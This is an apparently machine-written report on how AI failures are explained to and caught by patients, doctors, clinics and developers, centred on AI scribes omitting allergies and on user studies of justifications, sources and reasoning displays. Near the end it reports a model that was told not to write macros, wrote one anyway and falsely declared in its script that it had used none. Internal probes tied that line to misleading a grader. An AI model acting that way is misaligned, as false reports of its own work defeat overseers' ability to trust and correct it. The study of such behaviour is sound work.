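# Explaining AI Failures to End Users and to Developers: What Each Can Catch and Report

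## What a failure explanation is, who receives it and what they can do with it

A failure explanation is information meant to help someone see that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has failed, or why. It can be a warning beside an answer, a link to a source, a stated reason, an error log or a measurement taken inside the model. Users see what the system's developers choose to display, while developers can also search logs, run tests and examine the model itself. Explainable AI, the research field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people, has served both groups since the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Failure explanations matter for safety because developers can repair only the failures they learn about, and the first person to encounter a failure usually doesn't work for the developer.

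### A dropped allergy

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor reviews and signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, using recordings and scripts with no real patients, and checked the 565 resulting notes. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note contained a prescription and no allergy status. This section uses a version of that case in which the answer was "penicillin".

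The patient knows about the allergy and remembers mentioning it, but she may never read the note. The doctor heard her and has the draft on screen, but nothing in the draft shows that the allergy is missing. To notice, the doctor has to remember a conversation that may have been several patients ago. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis check 356 of their own drafts. The doctors found omissions in 18% of them, more than any other kind of error. Of the 960 notes from the same pilot that had edit data, doctors left 14.9% unchanged. Some of those notes no doubt needed no changes, so the figure is only weak evidence of how carefully doctors check their drafts, not a count of missed errors.

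The clinic sees much less. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 account of one medical group's trial, points out that scribe models are proprietary, so anyone outside the company has to rely on output metrics. A typical metric is the share of words that doctors change. Restoring the allergy adds perhaps three words to a note of several hundred, so a dashboard can't distinguish a doctor who restores it from one who misses it.

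The developer may hold the audio, the transcript, the draft and the doctor's edits, and it can run the consultation through the system again. Its staff cannot read every note, so it will probably rely on automated checks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the scribe audit, tested large language models (LLMs) as checkers of clinical notes. The LLMs could verify what a note contained but were poor at detecting what it left out. They did better when the researchers gave them a list of facts to look for one at a time.

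Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Allergy and medication problems were the largest group, with 111 of 618 findings. In a sample of notes, the share counted as flawed ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the reviewing models had to be. The audit did not measure how many of these failures a doctor signing the notes would catch.

Errors that no one catches can spread. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, slides for a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Lee warned that when an AI writes the next summary from earlier notes, it treats an error in them as confirmed history. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who spoke at the same workshop, described a real patient whose doctors had stopped the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus," an error that someone reading the note could at least see.

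### Failures, incidents and explanations

A failure is AI system behaviour that breaks a stated rule or a reasonable expectation, whether or not it causes harm. The missing penicillin line is a failure from the moment the draft appears. It becomes an incident once it causes harm, loss or a breach of policy, for instance when a second doctor reads the signed note, prescribes amoxicillin and the patient reacts.

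Official definitions make a similar distinction. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "AI incident" for events that led to harm and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly do so. A signed note that omits the allergy is a hazard in this sense if the patient has not yet had a reaction. The European Union's AI Act is stricter. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "serious incident" must involve death, serious harm to health or another grave outcome, so a mild rash would probably not qualify. A register that records only harmful events therefore omits the failures that a doctor caught in time, although the same defect causes both.

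Explanations differ in what they claim. Suppose the scribe displayed a marker next to the draft showing that allergies were discussed at minute four but not recorded. That would be a useful failure explanation, even though it doesn't include the cause. Now suppose the doctor instead asks the scribe why the field is empty, and it replies that the patient reported no relevant allergies. This reply, which is fluent but false, is a justification, meaning reasons offered for why an answer is right, which need not show how the system reached it. A faithful explanation would correctly describe what caused the output, for example that the speech recogniser garbled the word "penicillin" and the drafting model left the garbled word out.

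Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible to meet. Nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions drawn from these proxies can vary across tasks and models. Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning, but *State over Tokens* (2025) gathers studies in which that text omitted factors that had affected the answer, and warns that its careful appearance can give users unfounded confidence.

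In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) asks whether a narrator told only the outcome of a human choice could have explained it as convincingly as a language model does. If so, the plausibility of the model's explanation is no evidence that it has found the cause. The same test is useful for explanations of AI failures. The scribe's reply about the empty field fails it, because any language model shown a note that listed no allergies could have written that reply.

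### The four audiences

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) divides the people who want explanations into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. Developers want them for testing and debugging, and users want them to decide whether to act on an output or to defend having done so. In an example about an insurer, users include the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and the client whose policy is at stake. This group is too broad for tracing a failure, since the client may never see the tool.

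That group divides into three audiences, which are separate from the developer. The developer is the organisation that builds or trains the system, including its staff. The end user gives the system a task or reads its output; in the clinic, this is the doctor. The deployer is the organisation that uses someone else's system in its own work or product, here the clinic. An affected person is someone the output has consequences for, here the patient. A doctor who practises alone is both end user and deployer.

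*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar split and rates each group's knowledge. It rates doctors high on the subject matter and low on the technology, developers the reverse, and patients low on both. These ratings are fair for medicine in general, but the patient knows more about her own allergy than the doctor or the developer does.

The developer may also be more than one company. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people at ten private organisations for *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*. They described a typical chain in which one firm trains a model, a second builds a product on it and a third buys the product. A scribe could easily be supplied this way, and a complaint from the clinic would then have to go through the scribe company to reach the firm that trained the model.

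In interviews by Balayn and colleagues, several deployers admitted that they did not know what harms AI systems might cause, so they could not ask for information about them. A quality assessment team responsible for testing the models needed to know the customers and end users but had no way to reach them. Only 9% of participants mentioned needing to trace errors and outputs, compared with 53% who mentioned the model's design decisions. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional network, so these percentages do not represent the industry as a whole.

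### From failure to usable report

An oversight channel is a path by which someone notices a failure, reports it to someone able to act, and gets it corrected. Triage, the sorting of incoming reports by validity, cause and urgency, happens between the report and the correction. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposed a formal version that starts from the report. Individuals submit accounts of specific experiences, an administrator aggregates them over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator can be the developer, an outside body such as a regulator, or an organisation that uses the system, as in the paper's example of a hospital collecting reports about its scribe.

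Correction can happen in two places. A doctor who types the allergy back in has corrected one note. The scribe goes on dropping allergies for everyone else until the developer changes it, and for that the developer needs to know. A simple product gives the flow of information through the channel:

**expected usable reports = failures × share noticed × share reported × share usable**

The share reported is the fraction of noticed failures that people report, and the share usable is the fraction of reports that are usable. A usable report concerns a real failure and has enough detail for someone to find the cause. For the clinic, it must include at least the note, the line and what the patient actually told the doctor.

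An example with invented numbers shows how few failures can reach the developer as usable reports. Suppose a widely used system fails 10,000 times a day and people notice 20% of the failures, or 2,000. If they report 0.5% of those, they send 10 reports. If 10% of the reports are usable, the developer gets one usable report a day.

Doubling any of the three shares doubles the number of usable reports, but reporting is the bottleneck in this example because it has the most room for improvement. If people noticed every failure, the number would rise from one a day to five, and perfect report quality would raise it to ten. If people reported everything they noticed, it would rise to 200.

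The averages hide differences between kinds of failure. A defect that accounts for one failure in a thousand, or ten a day, produces a usable report at the same shares only about once every 1,000 days, or nearly three years. If nobody notices a certain kind of failure, its share noticed is zero and no reporting scheme will capture it. Dropped allergies may go almost unnoticed. The shares also affect one another, since a campaign for more reports may well bring in vaguer ones.

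Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured part of the chain in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, which studied comments that doctors in a large US hospital system typed into an AI scribe's feedback box. The doctors left 467 comments across 50,123 consultations, a rate of 0.93%, and the researchers set aside 77 of these as unrelated to safety. Of the 470 doctors, 415 left no comments and one wrote 151 of them.

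The remaining 390 comments do not show how many notes were flawed. At Davis, doctors who had agreed to check their drafts found fault with about 32% of them. If the other hospital system's notes were flawed as often, between two and three in every hundred flawed notes drew a comment. This is a rough calculation across different products and doctors, and it cannot separate noticing from reporting: doctors might have noticed 20% of the flaws and reported 12% of those, or noticed 80% and reported 3%. The result is still more than twenty times the 0.1% implied by the invented numbers, which may therefore underestimate how often volunteers with a feedback box in front of them report flaws. Dai and colleagues also warn that a lack of comments does not mean the notes are accurate, because doctors may fix an error without mentioning it.

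Making a report easier to send can make it harder to triage. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians could rate a tool's advice with a thumbs up or down. They rated 12.5% of 155,450 responses, and only 1,069 of the ratings were negative. A thumbs down takes a second to give, but on its own it doesn't show what went wrong, so whoever triages it has to guess.

### What each audience lacks

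Noticing a failure is of little use to someone who cannot act on it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argued that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Fitting intentions are those suited to the role, so an overseer must want to reduce risk while giving other people's interests due weight.

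How much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues left this vague on purpose, though they also listed vagueness as a limitation of their account. They wrote mainly about individual overseers but thought the definition would fit many roles around an AI system. It applies to the clinic roughly as follows.

| Audience | What it can do about the dropped allergy | What it tends to lack |
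|---|---|---|
| Patient (affected person) | Tell the doctor, if she sees the note | Epistemic access to the note; causal power over the scribe |
| Doctor (end user) | Restore the line; send feedback | Causal power over the scribe; epistemic access and self-control when rushed or tired |
| Clinic (deployer) | Suspend the scribe; press the developer for a fix | Epistemic access to individual failures and their causes |
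| Developer | Change the scribe for every clinic | Epistemic access to what was true in the consulting room |

The entries in the doctor's row depend most on working conditions. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure, exhaustion and automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking it, among the things that undermine oversight. They add role conflict, which weakens fitting intentions. A doctor with a full waiting room has a good reason to sign and move on. Developers face a role conflict too, because the company that judges whether a report is valid also sells the product.

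Sterz and colleagues also describe "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. A feedback box that nobody reads is also a pseudo-option. For an AI tool that recommends university applicants, they thought it might be enough if the overseer could disregard the output and forward problems to the provider. The same arrangement gives the doctor real power over one note, but whether it gives any power over the scribe depends on what the provider does with the reports.

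A failure explanation mainly supplies epistemic access, one of the four conditions. It can raise the share of failures that people notice. It can also raise the share of reports that are usable, since a doctor who can point to minute four of the recording has already done part of the triage. But a persuasive justification can just as easily lower the share of failures noticed, and experiments with users have tested for both effects. With the invented numbers, an explanation that doubled the share noticed to 40% would raise usable reports from one a day to two, but it would not help a clinic whose messages to the developer go unanswered.

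## Explanations given to end users and deployers, and whether they reveal errors

An AI system may show end users reasons for its answer, links to sources, a confidence figure, a summary of the model's reasoning or a warning that the system makes mistakes. This information can expose an error only if it differs when the answer is wrong and the user can see the difference. A warning that is the same beside every answer may make people more suspicious of all of them, or prompt some people to check, but it doesn't show which answers need checking.

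Reasons expose an error when they include something the user knows is false, or two claims that cannot both be true. Sources expose one when the user opens them and finds that they contradict the answer. Confidence figures help only if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and a reasoning summary, which drops some steps, helps only if it keeps the faulty one. None of these helps much with the missing penicillin allergy. If a scribe links each sentence of its note to a moment in the recording, the allergy has no link because no sentence mentions it. A confidence figure for the note's text doesn't cover what the scribe left out.

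### Reasons, sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine took its reasons as a more or less true account of how it had reached the answer. The researchers did not assume this and treated the reasons as justifications, in the sense used here. They then tested the effect of justifications in an experiment with 308 U.S. adults.

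Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a prepared response from a fictional system called Theta. Its answer was right or wrong, with or without a justification, and with or without three clickable sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once (a 2×2×2 design), so the researchers could compare how the same person reacted to different kinds of response. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, and they didn't tell those in the main study that Theta would be wrong half the time.

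| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Justification | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Justification and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

A justification alone raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 10. In the statistical model, which accounts for differences between people and between questions, a justification multiplied the odds of accepting a right answer by about 1.8. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers. Participants caught the most errors when shown sources alone, but they still rejected fewer than a third of the wrong answers.

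Participants rated justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7 when there were no sources). They were also less likely to question a wrong answer that came with a justification: 27.6% wrote a follow-up question, compared with 65.3% when Theta gave only the answer. Users often start to notice a failure when they ask a follow-up question, so this drop matters for oversight even where the user would have accepted the answer anyway.

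Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and participants clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Those who clicked rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but didn't click. Some of this gap may exist because more careful people chose to click. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Several participants wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor or invented sources could increase trust in the same way.

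Three of the twelve justifications for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta answered yes to a question about Brazil but then put the country's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. Participants accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the justification contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in three questions rather than being assigned at random, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference.

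### Errors inside the reasoning

A contradiction about population figures is easy to check. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find errors in longer step-by-step reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one image, a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers first checked the reasoning, then introduced a single kind of error into it for most of the scenarios. An omission left out a critical premise or step, a contradiction made two parts conflict, and a hallucination added a detail that was not in the image or the text.

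The researchers then asked a direct question: does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?

| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Participants missed about 60% of the omissions, and their agreement with the verdict fell only from 4.21 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six models that handle images and text. AI models given the same detection task as the participants were also worse at finding omissions than contradictions or hallucinations. Similarly, the LLM checkers of clinical notes were better at verifying what was present than what was absent.

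Adding confident phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds that a participant flagged an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, while agreement and trust stayed much the same. A survey that measured only users' trust in the system would have missed this effect.

Moral verdicts are an awkward test because a reader may reasonably think a missing premise wasn't needed. But the question told participants what to look for. A doctor signing a note gets no such prompt and may well find fewer omissions than they did.

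### Sensitivity and willingness to object

How often users object to wrong answers depends partly on how well they can tell wrong answers from right ones, and partly on how much doubt they need before they object. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed studying the two separately with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. They call the first sensitivity and the second response bias.

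Researchers can calculate both from the share of wrong answers that users reject and the share of right answers that they reject. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, which for this purpose become:

**d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)**

**c = −½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]**

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is zero when users reject right and wrong answers equally often. The criterion, c, measures response bias, and a higher value means that users want more evidence before they object.

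In a hypothetical case, users without an explanation reject 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. With an explanation, they reject 36% and 5%, respectively. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 50 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
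| Right answers rejected | 90 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Correct decisions | 860 | 891 |

The explanation has made users more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, without making them better at telling the two apart. Because most answers are right, users make more correct decisions overall, and an experiment that measured only overall accuracy would show an improvement. But they catch 14 fewer errors. If users report a fixed share of the errors they notice, the developer hears about 28% fewer failures. Their complaints are a little more reliable, since 44% of the answers they reject are actually wrong, up from 36%.

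The same formulas, applied to the overall percentages from Kim and colleagues, roughly suggest that sources mainly helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, while justifications mainly made people more willing to accept answers. With neither feature, d′ was −0.33, negative because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Sources alone raised d′ to 0.15. A justification alone raised it only to −0.17 but moved the criterion from 0.61 to 0.86. With both features, d′ was 0.10 and the criterion was 0.79.

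At those rates, adding a justification to sources gives more correct final answers whenever the system is right more than about 57% of the time, but users catch fewer of its errors however accurate the system is. A company that wants its customers to end up with correct answers therefore has a good reason to add the justification, even though anyone relying on those customers to find failures has a reason to leave it out.

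Benk and Miller found a comparable shift in an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. People who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there than people working alone. Their criterion, or threshold for saying so, was 0.19 lower, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation and cues about uncertainty. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle discriminated better, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. This suggests that having experts do the checking would not by itself remove the shift, although the experiment did not measure how often people caught the AI's errors.

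One group in the same experiment got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Their criterion stayed close to that of people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. Few deployers would buy a system that takes longer to use and makes no recommendation, so the design may suit audits and difficult cases better than routine work.

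### Experiments in which explanations helped

Some explanations help people find errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, along with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT-5 accepted 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. If the explanations had only made people more or less willing to object, one figure would have risen and the other fallen, so they must have helped people judge the answers. With explanations, participants scored 72.5% overall, compared with 60% for the AI alone, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

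The same team got a different result with visual puzzles. People who saw LLM explanations corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, while people who saw the system's probability for each option corrected 37.5%. The comparison is weak because the differences fell just short of statistical significance, with 20 people in each group, and the two displays used different AI models. In a smaller study, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people the AI's answer and then the explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

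A plausible reason for the contrast is that readers can compare an LSAT explanation with the sentences in the question, whereas a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. The experiments didn't test this, but it fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely make a person and an AI better together than either alone, because they rarely let the person verify the answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) discusses this argument.

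Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not verify the AI's answers at all. The researchers gave school leavers science and mathematics problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, paid them for correct judgments, and made half of the AI's answers wrong. Each of five groups of 25 saw a different display. The last column is d′, calculated from the first two.

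| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, every explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′), and the full reasoning did so as much as the two-sided display. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided display improved this ability. The two-sided display's best result was a drop of about seven points in acceptance of wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The design is promising but needs a larger trial.

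Participants found the full reasoning text helpful in 56.5% of cases, fewer than for any other explanation. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Bad reasoning seems to have made some readers doubt the answers, and a summary that tidies up the reasoning could remove that warning. Palod and colleagues point out that the largest AI companies appear to show users summaries instead of the original text.

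Better models may not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues define "error verifiability" as how well a justification lets a reader judge whether the answer is correct. Their measure sorts answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a reader would have judged it correctly without the justification. It weights the groups equally, so a reader gets no credit for accepting everything from a usually correct model. In their test with 19 undergraduates, justifications for mathematics answers lowered accuracy slightly, from 83.6% to 80.9%. The students could already work out most of the answers, so they had little to gain.

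For a larger comparison, the researchers used AI models as readers, whose judgments agreed moderately with the students'. Models that answered more accurately tended to give less verifiable justifications, and the drop was mainly in justifications for wrong answers. Training on human preferences had a similar effect. The researchers took wrong answers that had fooled the readers when shown alone and showed them again with justifications. For one small model, readers caught 71.7% of these answers before the model's preference training and 60.2% after it. People tend to prefer fluent answers, and fluency may remove the signs that help readers recognise an error. The most capable models in this comparison date from 2025, so it would be worth repeating with current ones.

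Rewriting the justifications in another style did not help, and neither did matching their wording to the model's real confidence. Two methods that brought in outside information did help. One pointed out where an answer disagreed with several other attempts by the model, and the other added the results of an external fact-check.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested giving users the outside information directly. Their 208 participants saw fact-checking claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty figure and two evidence passages that opened on a click in the same window. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They named the evidence as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which summarises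 the experiment, reports that 64% opened both passages for every claim and only three people opened none. It also reports that explanations did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation.

That is far more checking than Kim and colleagues saw with links to outside websites. The passages took less effort to open, but the task also differed. After trial runs, Warren and colleagues had changed it to make participants assess the AI system as well as the claim. They also found that people who trusted the system more relied on its explanations, while people who trusted it less relied on the evidence. Users who trust a system too much may therefore be the least likely to check its answers against the evidence.

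Evidence is a weaker check when the AI system also produced it. In *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), 20 people with no training in data visualisation used ChatGPT to make and interpret charts. The chart was both the output and the user's main means of checking ChatGPT's claims about the data. ChatGPT sometimes used totals and sometimes averages without indicating which, and that choice can reverse a conclusion such as which kind of film is most profitable. A note giving the calculation would show the choice, but would help only users who knew why it mattered.

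### What developers write for end users

Developers decide most of what end users see. In *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (2025), Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues asked 124 graduate students in a course on software engineering and machine learning to design explanations for a phone-based tool that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Of all the students in the course, 63% had worked or interned as data scientists and 51% as software engineers. Each participant spent about eight hours building web pages that explained the tool in general and one diagnosis to nurses, doctors and patients.

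Almost all of them (98%) marked regions of the eye image that had influenced the model, usually with an off-the-shelf tool and often without saying how to read the markings. Most (82%) gave evidence of accuracy, but only 2% met the requirement to use language that was clear and accessible to people without technical training. One participant printed a row of raw numbers from the explanation tool. Few of the pages for patients explained what the result meant for them or what to do next, and only about a third of participants discussed the system's limitations.

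The experiment also tested whether written policies would help. Participants received either a one-sentence policy or a detailed one with a list of requirements, and the policy stated one of two purposes or none. The stated purpose did not significantly affect compliance. Only the detailed version mentioned how to reduce the risks of misuse and how to report problems. It led more people to include this information, but compliance with both requirements stayed low. The detailed version did not make the language clearer, even though it specified an eighth-grade reading level. Almost nobody named the organisation responsible for the system, although every version required this in its first sentence, so a patient who was given a picture of her retina and suspected an error would not have known whom to tell.

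Thirty-one participants offered evidence that their language was accessible, but Abba Omar and colleagues agreed with only two. None of the 31 reported a readability score, and participants rarely suggested testing the pages with a user. One argued that engineers should spend more time on "actual systems" and less on documentation.

The participants were students doing homework, without access to nurses or patients, and a company with designers and medical staff should do better. The researchers also judged the pages themselves instead of testing them on end users. Still, the students had just attended lectures on explainability, which many working developers have not. The experiment suggests that a policy can get developers to add a missing item, but writing for readers unlike themselves probably takes practice and feedback from those readers.

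### What deployers can check

A deployer sees many outputs and may later learn what happened, so it can find patterns that no single user would notice. The developer usually supplies instructions for use and performance figures, and sometimes logs, but these can lack detail. Abba Omar and colleagues describe a commercial retinopathy product that reports a yes-or-no result, the input data, an image quality rating and a disclaimer. Its maker publishes only aggregate accuracy, which doesn't show how well the product works on a clinic's own patients.

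*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between correcting single outputs as they appear and monitoring a system's results over days or weeks. For example, a radiologist might correct one report, while a safety officer watches for a gradual fall in accuracy. The safety officer needs records that link the system's outputs to what doctors later found. Local validation is a one-off version of monitoring, in which the deployer runs the system on its own cases and compares the outputs with known outcomes to check whether the developer's figures hold.

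One such check tested a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. The model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The paper compared the model's scores with outcomes for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

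Epic had reported that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. A doctor at the bedside would have seen many false alarms and some missed cases, but would have struggled to work out either rate.

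Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The results of the check did reach Epic, which could change the model, but only after the model was in wide use and a university hospital had published them.

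Many hospitals do some checking of their own. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with more money, and those that built their own models, were more likely to have done these evaluations. The survey doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were, and they could have ranged from a study like Michigan's to a brief look at a dashboard. It also predates most hospitals' use of AI scribes.

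Small deployers also have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely. Michigan had 2,552 sepsis cases, enough to estimate the share the model caught to within about two percentage points. If a hospital had only 20 cases and the model caught about a third of them, the hospital could conclude only that the true share was between roughly 12% and 54%. To narrow that range, it would need to wait for more cases or pool its data with other hospitals.

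Deployers also control the conditions in which people read the outputs. The EU's AI Act makes providers, roughly the developers, responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that placing this responsibility on providers doesn't match the causes of the bias, which include motivation and the organisation of work as well as system design. For example, a clinic can give doctors more time to review their notes, which an on-screen explanation can't do.

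The clinic sees no later outcome that would reveal most of the allergies the scribe drops, so it would have to check a random sample of notes against recordings or a list of facts from each consultation. If the scribe drops an allergy in one note in a hundred, the clinic must check about 300 notes to have a 95% chance of finding one case. If it drops an allergy in one note in a thousand, the clinic must check about 3,000. A small practice is unlikely to manage that, but a developer that holds notes from many clinics could run the check across all of them.

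## Diagnostic tools for developers, and what they find

A developer with notes from many clinics can count missing allergies, compare the consultations in which the scribe left one out, rerun a consultation with a single change, search the model's training data, and measure what happens inside the model as it drafts. Doctors and clinics can do little of this. These methods have traced real faults to their causes, but in tests, the tools that examine a model's internals most closely have often helped less than better ways of questioning the model from outside.

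### Pooled logs and controlled reruns

A single odd answer may be due to chance. Developers can pool logs from many users to see whether a failure recurs and what the affected requests have in common. They can then test a suspected cause by changing one thing in the input, collecting many new answers, and comparing how often the failure occurs with and without the change.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated both steps in *Would this change your answer?*. Their pipeline, CHIVE, ran tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real ChatGPT conversations, through the model under study and collected 30 answers to each. One AI model flagged unexpected behaviour, and an AI investigator then tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers, writing that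 randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9 when the real range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers, so the misleading names caused most of the errors.

This kind of investigation costs about $1 to $2, and anyone who can query the model can run one. But a user has to notice the mistake first, and a doctor using an AI scribe can't edit its instructions or run the recording through it again.

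In a system with several parts, the developer can also replace or remove one part at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a version of this called differential testing, in which engineers change only one of the agent, the software around it or its environment, and check whether the failure persists. To find out why the penicillin allergy is missing from the note, the scribe's developer could give the drafting model a typed transcript that includes the word "penicillin". If the allergy now appears in the note, the speech recogniser probably missed it. If it is still missing, the fault lies in the drafting model or in something after it. The developer would need to run each version several times, because the output varies.

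### Full reasoning records and summaries

The developer can keep the full record of a model's written reasoning, but the largest AI companies appear to show users only summaries, as Palod and colleagues noted. A user may never see the line where the scribe's model treats the allergy as small talk, while a developer who finds it can search for similar lines across thousands of runs.

Even the full record can omit what drove the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a training task in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was instructed not to write macros. It wrote one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. Its written reasoning did not explain the line. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced text about misleading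 a grader. If that translation is right, a user reading the full record would have learned no more about the motive than one reading a summary.

### Looking inside the model

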